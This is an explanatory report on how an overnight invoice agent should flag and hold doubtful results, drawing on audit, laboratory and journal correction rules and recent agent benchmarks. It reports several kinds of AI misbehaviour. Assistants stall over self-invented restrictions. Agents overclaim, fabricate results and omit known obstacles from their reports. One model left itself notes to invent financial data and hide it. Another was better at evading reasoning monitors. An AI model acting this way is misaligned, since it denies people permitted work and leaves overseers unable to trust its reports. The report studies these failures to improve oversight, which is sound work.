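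Some recipients are impossible to find, for example when the agent has saved a file in a shared folder that keeps no record of its readers. Salas's bypass test suggests that the agent's own log is not enough to rule out missing recipients, because a log that omits one can look complete. Comparing the log with the mail server's records, or with access records for folders that keep them, would find some missing readers. These records would not show an exported spreadsheet that somebody forwarded from a private account, so the agent also has to ask the people it can reach where else the figures went.

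## Telling people that an earlier result is in doubt

Holding the 140 doubtful totals doesn't explain why the payments are missing. The invoice agent also needs to issue a *validity caveat*, a notice added to an already reported result to explain why it may be wrong. A *retraction* goes further and tells people to stop using the result. Written rules cover this situation for auditors, listed companies, medical laboratories and scientific journals.

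### Auditors and listed companies

An auditor examines a company's accounts and issues a report that investors then rely on. The rule for facts that come to light afterwards is in the PCAOB's *AS 2905*, a standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies (the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board). An auditor has no duty to keep looking for errors once the report is out. The duty begins when new information arrives that the auditor would have investigated during the audit:

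1. The auditor finds out, as soon as practicable, whether the information is reliable and whether the facts already existed on the date of the report.
2. If so, the auditor asks whether the facts would have changed the report, and whether people who rely on the accounts, or are likely to, would consider them important. The time since the accounts came out counts here.
3. If the answer to both is yes, the auditor advises the company to tell those people. Where the company can quickly work out the effect, it issues revised accounts. If its next accounts are about to appear, it can put the revision there.
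4. If working out the effect needs a long investigation and a revision looks necessary, the company tells people not to rely on the accounts and that revised ones will follow.
5. If the company refuses, the auditor warns every director. The auditor then tells the company to stop attaching the audit report to the accounts, and notifies regulators and everyone known to be relying on it.

Under the fourth step, a company doesn't need to know the right figures before it tells people to stop using the wrong ones.

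The standard also limits what an auditor can say when they have to warn outsiders. The notice should be precise and factual, go no further than necessary, and avoid comments on anybody's conduct or motives. If the company's lack of cooperation has prevented a proper investigation, the auditor can leave out the details, but must still believe that the accounts are likely to be misleading before sending the notice.

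The PCAOB's new standard *AS 2901*, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, covers a case closer to the agent's, in which the auditor's own work was deficient. The auditor must respond unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report, and a report included in the company's latest filing normally counts as relied on. The invoice agent could likewise assume that someone is relying on any total in the payment file.

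When a company decides that investors should no longer rely on its past accounts, it must report the decision under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, the form for significant events that can't wait for the next regular report. SEC staff don't accept a mention in a quarterly or annual report as a substitute. Most Form 8-K disclosures are due within four business days of the event, according to an SEC guide for investors. If the company's auditor later reaches the same conclusion, the company doesn't have to file a second form, according to a published answer from SEC staff.

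According to an SEC staff speech, the notice is meant to tell investors to stop relying on the accounts. Item 4.02 does not require the company to explain the weakness in its controls that allowed the error, although the company should consider whether leaving this out would mislead people. An agent can likewise send its warning before it knows why the table was bad.

The company decides when an error is serious enough, which is the rule's weak point. Chung and Cohen (2019) write in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that the rule lacks clear guidelines on this, which has raised concerns that firms disclose errors through less visible channels. An agent told to report "significant" errors would have the same discretion. A numerical threshold, like the 12.5% for holding an invoice, leaves less discretion.

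### Laboratories and journals

The US rules for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA, are much shorter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a laboratory that detects errors in results it has reported must do three things:

1. Promptly notify the person who ordered the test and, if applicable, the person using the results.
2. Promptly issue corrected reports to the same people.
3. Keep copies of both the original report and the corrected one.

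This duty begins when the laboratory detects an error. If the laboratory only suspects an error, a separate rule requires it to re-evaluate results since the last good control.

Journals can publish an *expression of concern*, a notice that a paper may have a serious problem. Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which updated its guidance on retractions in 2025 and published separate guidance on expressions of concern. The criteria below come from Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, with an equivalent from the invoice run.

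| Notice | When a journal uses it | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error leaves the conclusions intact | The agent misspelt a supplier's name |
| Expression of concern | The concerns are significant and credible, but the evidence is inconclusive | Foreign-currency totals disagree with the bank |
| Retraction | Clear evidence shows that the findings are unreliable | The central bank's rates show that the table is wrong |

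A journal may also have to retract a review whose conclusions rely on papers that other journals have corrected or retracted. The journal traces which conclusions depend on those papers, just as the agent traces which totals used the table.

Editors should publish an expression of concern if resolving a credible problem will take some time, such as several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. An expression of concern can end in no change, in a correction or retraction, or with the matter unresolved. Once editors are convinced that a paper is unreliable, they should retract it as soon as possible, even if the authors are slow to cooperate. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many flawed papers, told Retraction Watch that "as soon as possible" is too vague and that a notice should appear within a few weeks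 of the decision. COPE's chair replied that cases vary too much for a fixed limit.

Editors also shouldn't wait for a university to finish a misconduct inquiry. COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explains in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that editors judge whether a paper is credible and leave the question of blame to the university. The auditors' ban on comments about motives also separates credibility from blame.

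In *Scientific Misconduct*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks journals to link the retraction and the article to each other and to label the article as retracted in its abstract, full text and PDF. When a journal retracts a large batch for the same reason, COPE recommends that each notice explain that the article is one of a group, and that the journal offer a fresh review to authors who may have had no part in the fraud. In the invoice run, a fresh review would spare invoice 655, because a contract supports its total independently of the table.

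### What the agent can take from these rules

All four professions can issue a warning before a corrected result exists. Auditors and journals can also issue one before the inquiry is over, if people are relying on the result and the inquiry will be long.

Auditors and laboratories contact the users they know about. Companies and journals don't know who most of their readers are, so they publish notices in a fixed place where readers can look. The agent should do both by messaging the accounts staff and marking each total in the file. Laboratories and journals also keep the original.

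The rules put less weight on identifying which results are still sound, although a precise notice partly does this by limiting the doubt to particular accounts or papers. An agent should list the sound results on a separate line. If the accounts staff couldn't tell which totals were safe and held all 800, holding the 660 sound ones would cost $3,300, more than twice the expected loss from ignoring the first mismatch and paying the other 140.

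A caveat needs to cover which results are in doubt, what the agent found, how likely an error is, what is unaffected, what to do in the meantime, and when the next update will come. Suppose a second foreign-currency total has disagreed with the bank, the agent has held the 140 totals, and it writes to the accounts staff at 04:15.

| Part | Useful notice | Poor notice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line | 140 foreign-currency payments on hold: exchange rates probably wrong | Data quality notification |
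| Which results | The 140 foreign-currency totals reported between 23:00 and 04:00. The attached list gives the invoice numbers. | Some invoice totals may contain inaccuracies. |
| What the agent found | Two of these totals disagree with the bank's records. Both came from the exchange-rate table loaded at 23:00, and so did the other 138. | An anomaly arose during processing. |
| How likely | About 87% that the table is wrong, assuming that one table in 50 is bad. The bank's records could also be at fault. | The figures may or may not be reliable. |
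| What is unaffected | The other 660 totals did not use this table. Their payments will go out at 09:00 as usual. | |
| What to do | Please do not pay, quote, change or delete the 140 totals. They will miss the 09:00 run unless you release them. | Please review all figures carefully before use. |
| Next update | 06:00, after a comparison with the central bank's published rates, even if that settles nothing. | Further information will follow in due course. |

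Every sentence in the poor notice is true, but someone who reads it at 08:50 has ten minutes to review 800 totals and doesn't know where to start, so they would reasonably ignore it.

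## What AI agents do when late evidence arrives

The 04:15 notice comes from an invented agent that found a mismatch, traced it to the exchange-rate table, held the right payments and told the right people. A real agent could go wrong in three ways. It might miss the mismatch and process invoice 801 as if the bank record had agreed. It might notice but not act, for example by writing "total disagrees with bank" in its notes and leaving all 140 totals in the payment file. Or it might act without telling anyone, by loading a better table for the remaining invoices while the accounts staff keep trusting the earlier totals.

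Since 2025, researchers have measured some of what AI agents do when late evidence arrives, mostly in agents that do scientific research or software work. Support is strongest for the finding that agents notice such evidence without acting on it, and weakest for the finding that they act on it without telling anyone.

### Results that arrive in the middle of a job

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle results that arrive late. In each of its 200 tasks, a main agent hands parts of the job to subagents running on the same model and keeps working while they run. A controller program holds back one important result, usually until the main agent has done the work that the result bears on. In one task, the main agent is filing an invoice and receives the invoice's details after it has checked the folder and the summary table.

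A late result does not always look like a correction. In another task, one subagent reports that some software passes its tests, and then another changes the code during cleanup. The test report no longer describes the software the agent is about to release, but no message marks the report as out of date.

For each late result, the researchers specified what the agent had to change, leave alone, avoid doing and check again. Half of the score depends on meeting these conditions and half on the final state of the work. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It met two of the three conditions that applied and produced an acceptable proposal, so it scored (2/3 + 1)/2, or 83 out of 100.

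Most runs went much worse. Nine agents each attempted every task three times, and their overall scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5.

| What arrives late | Average score of the nine agents |
|---|---|
| A repeat of a report that the agent has already used | 8.6 |
| News that a subagent has failed | 12.2 |
| A complete result after a partial one | 21.3 |
| An authoritative result after the agent has acted | 29.1 |
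| Evidence that conflicts with an earlier conclusion | 31.2 |
| An out-of-date report | 40.2 |
| A result that widens what the work must cover | 57.5 |
| A key result that is slow to come because resources are short | 60.7 |

The bank mismatch is closest to the conflicting evidence case, where agents scored 31.2. The two lowest scores are harder to interpret because some of the zeros come from agents that stopped too early, not from bad responses. A run scores zero if the main agent finishes before the late result reaches it. Unattended agents face the same risk, since they can't receive a late finding after their run has ended.

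To see how much the late result influenced the agents, Zeng and colleagues also replayed what three of the models did when they never saw it. Those replays scored between 3.7 and 16.1, while the same models' normal responses scored between 19.2 and 39.7. A reference program written for each task scored at least 96.4. So late evidence changes what agents do, but much less than it should.

Late arrival also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed. The average was 26.0% when results arrived one by one and 29.7% when the researchers delivered them all together, after every subagent had finished. The gap is small, and the subagents' work varied between runs, but all nine agents did better with the single delivery.

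The researchers tried to fix this by instructing three agents to rebuild the whole remaining plan after every result while keeping finished work. Scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the agents made 7.5% to 10.2% more calls to the model. Nobody checked whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so either the replanning did little or the agents largely skipped it.

*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines replanning more closely. In its experiments, an agent writes a program and a reviewing model inspects it while it runs. Depending on the condition, the reviewer can only let the program continue, can also edit the next step's inputs, or can also replace the rest of the program. In one task, the agent has a limited number of tool calls but its program reads student records one at a time, and the best repair is to replace the loop with one that reads them in batches.

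Leaving the program alone solved 13 of 20 file-handling tasks. Reviewers that could replace the rest of the program solved 15 or 16 when they reasoned at length, but only 10 to 13 when they answered quickly. In two failed runs, the reviewer wrote a good replacement and then interrupted that replacement at a later review. On a larger set of 585 tasks involving everyday apps, letting reviewers replace the rest of the program solved only two more tasks overall. These results all come from one DeepSeek model, but they fit the small gain in *Async-RBench*. An agent that reconsiders everything at each surprise can undo its own repairs. Once the invoice agent has placed a sensible hold, it should therefore probably leave the hold in place until a check comes back.

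### Evidence that agents overlook

A low score doesn't show whether the agent missed the evidence or saw it and responded badly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart from what agents wrote as they worked. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific fields, on tasks that ranged from setting up a molecular simulation to working out which ions a solution contains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step, for example as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief, and the researchers searched the labels for patterns.

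| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

These figures sound worse than they are because they include runs in which nothing contradicted the agent, and an agent whose first idea was right has no belief to update. The 26% therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore a refutation. Agents left results unused most often in routine procedures (82% of runs), which are the tasks they did best, and least often where they had to form and test hypotheses (60%), so ignoring a result must often be harmless. But an agent with this habit would also miss the occasional result that matters, such as one bank mismatch among hundreds of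 matches.

The models in this study are at least a generation old by now. Ríos-García and colleagues attributed only 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the choice of harness and 41.4% to the AI model's reasoning ability, and concluded that better harnesses won't fix the problem. That may be right for reasoning in general, but it is less convincing for particular actions, since a gate in the harness prevented most of the damage in CAVE-Bench.

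Agents can also miss a fault because the check they wrote has the same fault. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, for 15 research directions that nobody had published on. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up paper on each direction, 135 papers in all. Lee, Kim and colleagues read 64 of the runs by hand, and in 58 they found the agent treating a limited check as proof of something wider, or accepting a result despite evidence against it.

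In one of these runs, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent then built its completion check from the launcher's list instead of the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 experiments complete when four planned ones were missing. The agent trusted this check in later reviews too. An invoice agent that tested its conversions against the same table it had used to make them would likewise miss any errors in the table.

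### Why a model stands by a wrong answer

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested whether language models take back wrong answers that they have the knowledge to reject. They used questions that often draw wrong answers, such as naming a politician born in New York City, to which a model might reply "Hillary Clinton". They kept only the mistakes that the model could recognise, as when it gave Clinton's correct birthplace in answer to a separate question. Then they let the model continue writing from the wrong answer and counted how often it took the answer back.

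| Model | People who fit two conditions | Celebrities identified by a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The three models, all small, retracted at most about a quarter of the answers they could recognise as wrong. Between 77% and 99% of the answers they did retract were wrong.

Yang and Jia tested whether the models had detected their mistakes without reporting them or had represented the wrong answers as true while writing them. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on true and false answers to unrelated questions. When applied to the models' own answers, the probe was poor at telling right from wrong but good at predicting which answers a model would take back. The models mostly did not take back answers that their internal state represented as true at that moment, even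 though they could give contradicting information when asked a separate question.

When the researchers pushed the models' internal state towards "incorrect", the models took back more than 70% of their answers, compared with almost none after a push towards "correct". The push also affected whether a model kept writing. On the questions with two conditions, Llama stopped straight after its answer 74% of the time without a push, but only 0.2% of the time after a push towards "incorrect". Continuing gave it room to mention the birthplace that exposed the mistake. The 70% includes right answers as well as wrong ones, so the push makes a model more likely to retract its answers but doesn't make it accurate.

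On this evidence, agents fail to retract results mainly because they don't notice that something is wrong. It is therefore more useful to ask about the facts behind a result than whether the result is right. Asking "Is invoice 412 right?" encourages the model to defend its total, while asking "What was the euro worth in dollars on that date?" may bring out something that contradicts it.

It is unclear how far this applies to the models behind today's agents. The link between internal state and retraction also appeared in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often interrupt themselves to take something back. Nobody seems to have repeated the retraction test on them. The test also covers only an answer the model has just written, not a total it reported five hours earlier.

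### Noticing a problem and carrying on

More capable models often notice that something is wrong. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice biology questions, each with a dataset on gene activity in individual cells. They made altered copies of each dataset, removing the evidence for the correct answer in some and reversing it in others so that the data supported a different answer. They checked each change with a statistic chosen in advance.

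One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The researchers had deleted the right answer, the gene PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting".

Across three Claude models, agents in 35% of the runs without the evidence said the data couldn't decide the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. Agents did better when the evidence was reversed, following it in 61% of runs and keeping the original answer in 30%.

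Not all of this should count as failure. PECAM1 is the biologically correct answer, and the question gave agents no way to decline. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the credit agents earned for giving the original answer after the evidence was gone fell by more than half. Background knowledge also explains much of the resistance to reversed evidence. Agents could analyse the data, but they often gave more weight to what they already knew. On ten questions about genes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93% when the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes.

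That is mildly encouraging for the invoice run, since no model has prior knowledge of what invoice 412 should come to. But the agent's own earlier total might have the same effect as prior knowledge. Zhang and Li's study can't settle this, because they gave each version of the data to a fresh run, so no agent saw the evidence change.

Most runs that kept the original answer after the evidence reversed never mentioned a conflict. But each run also had to state, in a separate field, whether the data supported its answer. Only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the new evidence. A required field for doubts may therefore lead an agent to report doubts that it leaves out of its main answer.

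Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, found the same gap in longer work. They turned published science into 100 research tasks and ran each with eight combinations of model and harness. Every run ended with the agent reviewing its own report. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical flaw and then reported its conclusion unrevised. One agent, forecasting how much heating and cooling buildings would need, found that the baseline for its comparison was broken. It did not make the one-line fix, and it opened its abstract with the faulty claim.

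The 82.5% figure is somewhat uncertain because another AI agent assigned the labels. It agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs, but the researchers treat this group of labels as less certain than the rest. The agent also had to cover every stage of the research, and a checking program sent back thin analyses, which may have made it more likely to find faults. Even if half of these labels were wrong, the pattern would still appear in about two runs in five.

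Fei and colleagues' explanation is that a self-review is more text from the same model, and nothing in the system makes the report depend on it. They suggest that the harness could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this.

Lee and colleagues saw something milder in 34 of the 64 runs they read, where the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for less instead of going back to fix it. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, found that its method lost to the baseline on the full dataset and did worse on all three new materials. It had already tried hard to improve the method, and it wrote the paper around these results. This is a failure on a benchmark that asks for a successful method, but it could be the right thing for an agent to do at 04:00, because the auditors' and journals' rules allow a warning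 to go out before anybody has a corrected figure.

Doubt is dangerous when an agent records it but does not act on it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, had six AI systems act as personal assistants in simulated lives lasting 60 days. Each of the eight simulations contained 24 problems for the assistant to discover and deal with, such as an insurer chasing a premium that the bank showed as paid. The researchers scored recognition and action separately, so their results show how many problems the systems recognised in time but did not act on.

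| System | Problems recognised in time | Problems acted on | Share of recognised problems acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 77.8% | 68.6% | 88% |
| Gemini | 48.1% | 37.5% | 78% |
| Qwen | 54.3% | 40.8% | 75% |
| Fable | 54.9% | 40.6% | 74% |
| DeepSeek | 78.1% | 57.1% | 73% |
| Grok | 50.2% | 28.0% | 56% |

In one case that resembles the invoice run, DeepSeek and Grok each found a credit note for a supplier payment and a record that still showed the full debit. Grok noted the conflict and chose a condition to watch for. DeepSeek got confirmation and carried out the approved action before the deadline.

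Some systems also waited because of rules that didn't exist. Self-imposed restrictions were the main problem in 18.9% of the 1,936 failures that the researchers classified. One agent had a request rejected, saved this in its memory as an instruction to wait for another record, and was still waiting days later. When the researchers corrected a planted note that wrongly banned contact with someone, the agents resumed the enquiries they were allowed to make and still obeyed genuine bans. Reminders to act restarted some stalled tasks, but later steps could still miss the deadline. An invoice agent that made up a rule against disturbing the accounts staff could likewise wait until the payments had gone out.

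### What agents leave out of their reports

People who rely on an agent's results usually know only what it reports. Of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*, 114 failed the honesty check, even though each agent could return to its work up to five times and judge whether it was finished. In 85 papers the numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had never completed.

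Newer models falsely claimed to have completed work much less often. Claude Opus 5 did so in 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 4 and GPT-6 Astra in 1. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favored its own papers, but that can't explain the improvement between the two Claude models.

Fei and colleagues found overclaiming that buried negative results in 78.1% of their runs, and reports describing a method that the agent's code didn't implement in 72.1%. The file that contradicted the report was often in the agent's own folder, so some of this may be carelessness, with the agent writing up the work it had planned instead of the work it did. Fabricated results varied far more between models, appearing in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max.

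A report can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In the card's safety overview, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

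This doesn't contradict the progress in *Into the Unknown*, where the judge was mostly looking for false statements. A report can contain nothing false and still leave out the obstacle, so a model can make fewer false statements while omitting more obstacles. An invoice agent that couldn't open the central bank's rates at 04:10 and wrote only "exchange rates reviewed" would be omitting one. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the omission either, since thezvi also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of that reasoning in some tests.

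Deliberate concealment also happens. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one case a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said that models often followed such instructions to hide mistakes, but that the six reports didn't indicate how common the behaviour was.

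All of this evidence concerns what an agent writes about a job as it finishes. Acting without telling would be slightly different, because the agent would find an error in results people already had, correct its later work and never mention the earlier results. OpenAI's finding makes that plausible but is indirect evidence.

### The test that nobody seems to have run

None of these experiments puts an agent in the invoice agent's position, where other people already have its results. In *Async-RBench* the late result arrives while the agent is still working on the task. The research agents reviewed their papers before submitting them. The Tether experiments came closer, but they measured whether the agent went on to publish an item, and nobody had received anything that needed withdrawing. CAVE-Bench starts from finished work, but every accusation in it is false.

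A suitable test could closely resemble the invoice run. The agent would report results for several hours, and evidence of a fault would appear before other programs read those results at a fixed time. The fault would be real in some runs and a false alarm in others, and each hold and each error would carry a penalty. The scoring would record separately whether the agent noticed the evidence, which results it held, and whether it warned the people using them in time for them to act.

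The test should also vary where the doubt comes from, because agents have done too much in some experiments and too little in others. Agents in CAVE-Bench often undid sound work when somebody blamed them for a problem, but did so much less often when the doubts were in their own notes. Research agents kept conclusions that they had found to be flawed in their own reviews. Perhaps agents respond more to a person's complaint than to the evidence. If so, an agent working alone at night would be especially likely to do too little. The two sets of experiments used different models and tasks, so for now this is only a guess.

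## Standing instructions, and what to do when nobody answers

An agent that doubts its results at night can rely only on the general guidance its developer trained it to follow and whatever the company running it arranged before everyone went home. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their guidance, and Microsoft has published a draft.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith want a model to raise concerns before starting a task instead of abandoning it midway. They compare this to a surgeon who has doubts about an operation and should decline it beforehand, because stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing or never starting.

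They also fault overcaution, such as checking in more often than a simple task requires or adding unnecessary caveats. On long unattended jobs, they advise the model to find a way to ask a person its question, and to keep working and make reversible choices in the meantime. The best time to pause is just before a destructive action.

For the invoice run, that advice amounts to a partial stop. The surgeon example fits less well here, because stopping after 800 invoices leaves 800 finished totals and nothing half-done. It fits better where half-finished work is dangerous, such as a transfer that has left one account but not reached the other.

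OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the new examples:

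- A model may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, it must stop.
- A model that books a business trip must first propose limits, such as $4,000 and 24 hours. It may not exceed them, even if doing so would help the user.
- A model told to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means learns that only bereaved travellers qualify. It must admit that it failed and may not invent a death in the family.
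- A model that discovers, in the middle of a task, that some tests of AI models are running unsupervised must stop work and alert people.

In the invoice example, the warning sign appears before the payment, so the example doesn't cover a model that notices the changed bank details after paying three invoices.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes a new section in the revised Model Spec that requires models to support correction and shutdown and to report any sign that human oversight has failed. He regrets that users can now explicitly switch off the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which used to bind every user. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision also gives clearer guidance on when a side effect needs authorisation.

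In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) told models to do nothing by default when two of its highest-level rules conflict. A doubtful exchange-rate table isn't a conflict of that kind, but the invoice run shows a problem with using inaction as a general fallback. The payment software will pay whatever is in the file at 09:00, so an agent that does nothing has in effect chosen to let the payments go out.

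Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, is the strictest about unfinished work. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must count any breach of the code as a failure. Under this code, an agent that came to doubt the approved table would leave the 110 pending foreign invoices unpaid rather than use a source of rates the company had forbidden. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft will guide models from 2027, so it has not yet shaped any model's behaviour.

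Models also do not always follow published guidance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models' scores for compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those tests predate the October revision, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow that version either (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

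None of the three documents settles what a model should do about results it has already reported. The invoice agent is like a surgeon who learns in the evening that the morning's instruments may not have been sterile. Anthropic asks its models to be honest about their mistakes, and OpenAI's rule on side effects arguably covers a wrong total in a payment file. But neither company specifies how likely an error must be before the model reports it, whether the model may withdraw a result without asking, or whom it should tell when the user is asleep. Microsoft's rule about breaches doesn't help, because an agent that relied on a bad table in good faith has broken no rule.

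### A doubt at 04:00 with nobody awake

The company running the agent therefore has to supply the missing part. In the invoice run, it could give the agent a call list, a time limit and a default action for when nobody replies. Suppose that at 04:10 a second foreign-currency total also disagrees with the bank, which raises the probability of a bad table to 87%.

| Time | What the agent does |
|---|---|
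| 04:00 | Holds the 140 reported foreign-currency totals and moves the 110 pending ones to the end of its queue |
| 04:15 | Sends the notice to the accounts staff and phones the first person on the call list |
| 04:30 | Phones the second person if the first hasn't acknowledged the message |
| Until 06:54 | Processes the 290 dollar invoices |
| 06:00 | Sends the promised update |
| 06:54 to 08:00 | Converts the 110 foreign invoices and saves the totals as drafts, outside the payment file |
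| 08:45 | If nobody has replied, applies the default and reports that all 250 payments will miss the 09:00 run |
| 10:00 | Hands the decision to the person named in advance |

The hold comes before the message because it takes only a moment, anyone can reverse it, and it stays in place if the agent crashes at 04:05. Because the agent might fail, the default should also need no further action from it. If the plan were to release the totals now and pull them at 08:45, the money would go out if the agent lost its connection at 08:40.

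The 04:15 notice should tell a half-awake reader what the agent will do if they go back to sleep without replying. The agent should treat only a reply as an acknowledgement, because an email that the mail server has accepted may still be unread.

The value of a phone call depends on what the person who answers can do. Holding all 250 foreign invoices costs $1,250. Someone who can only find out whether the table is good would save that money 13% of the time, when it is good, or about $164 on average. Someone who can also approve a replacement table before 09:00 could save nearly all of the $1,250, because the agent would have time to recalculate the totals and pay on schedule. The call list should start with someone who can approve a replacement, even if somebody else knows more about exchange rates.

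The time limit should be the last moment at which a reply could still change the outcome. If releasing the payments takes 15 minutes, that is 08:45. A fixed wait of 30 minutes would be worse, because it could end before someone reads the message at 07:00. With the hold in place, waiting does no extra harm until the payment run. Similarly, an unanswered alarm on Toyota's line stops it only at a fixed point.

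Holding is the right default here because a late payment can go out the next day, whereas a wrong one may never be recovered. But the right default can change with the controls available. Suppose the payment software can't hold a single invoice, so the agent can only cancel the whole 09:00 run. The agent has kept the 110 pending foreign invoices out of the file, which leaves 1,090 totals, 140 of them in doubt. Cancelling would cost $5,450, while letting the run go ahead would cost about $4,860 on average, even though the table is probably bad. The cheaper default would then be to let the payments go, wake somebody who can edit the file, and prepare refund requests. Few managers would want an agent to make that decision on its own.

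### Who may restart the work

If the second check had matched, the agent could have kept checking and lifted its own hold once the table looked sound, since nobody else knew about the hold. After the notice has gone out, a person should decide whether to lift the hold. Somebody may have told a supplier to expect a late payment, and if the hold is then lifted without explanation, the supplier will still expect one.

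The instructions need to name the person who decides and a deputy. "The accounts staff" is too vague, because each member of a group can assume that another has dealt with it. The hold also needs a review date. If it costs $5 a day for each invoice, at 87% it is worth keeping for just under seven days. After that, the company would have done better to pay the invoices and recover any money paid in error.

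An agent should also be careful about who is lifting the hold, because fraudsters posing as suppliers may try to release a blocked payment by email. Clubic describes another example from the Model Spec, in which a model applying security rules from a company's internal wiki finds an order to switch off two-factor login and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model must pause and ask for confirmation, because someone may have tampered with the page. Instructions to release held payments likewise need to come through a channel that outsiders can't write to, and a repeated request by the same unverified route shouldn't count as confirmation.

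If a person stopped the agent, the agent must not restart itself, even if it is sure that the stop was a mistake. The Model Spec and Microsoft's draft both state this rule firmly. The agent can still argue against the stop in a message, if it can still send one.

### Whether the operator or the agent should set the default

The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, knows things that the agent usually doesn't, such as which suppliers would cut off deliveries over a late payment, what a refund costs and who answers the phone at night. It also bears the loss. If the operator sets a default in advance, staff can plan around it and an auditor can check whether the agent followed it.

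A default that the agent chooses at 04:00 may also be unreliable. Agents tend to overrate their own work, and one trying to finish the job may too readily decide that a mismatch is harmless. Agents also invent restrictions, as the assistants in *OptionWorld* did, so an agent without a rule may make up a bad one.

The case for letting the agent decide is that nobody can foresee every fault. Ariane 5's guidance units shut down exactly as their specification required. An instruction to "hold everything after any mismatch" would stop the whole run on about 67 nights in 1,000, mostly because of false alarms. An instruction to "hold if more than 5% of totals disagree with the bank" would not trigger a hold for two mismatches among 800 invoices. The agent can see what kind of mismatch has occurred and which results depend on the table.

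Askell and Carlsmith generally favour judgment over rules, arguing that rules fail in situations their writers didn't anticipate. But they make exceptions where errors are serious enough that predictability matters, where individual judgment may be unreliable, and where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. An overnight payment run arguably meets all of these conditions. It's harder to say the same of summarising news articles, where a wrong call wastes a few minutes of somebody's time.

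The operator can sensibly set the quantities that don't depend on the night's events: the cost of a hold and of a wrong payment, the time limit, the call list and what happens if nobody replies. The agent then estimates how likely the fault is and which results it affects. This leaves the agent a great deal of discretion, since an agent that wanted to avoid a hold could report a low probability, such as 12%. The operator can limit this discretion by fixing a few triggers that need no estimate, such as a rule that two mismatches from the same table always mean a hold.

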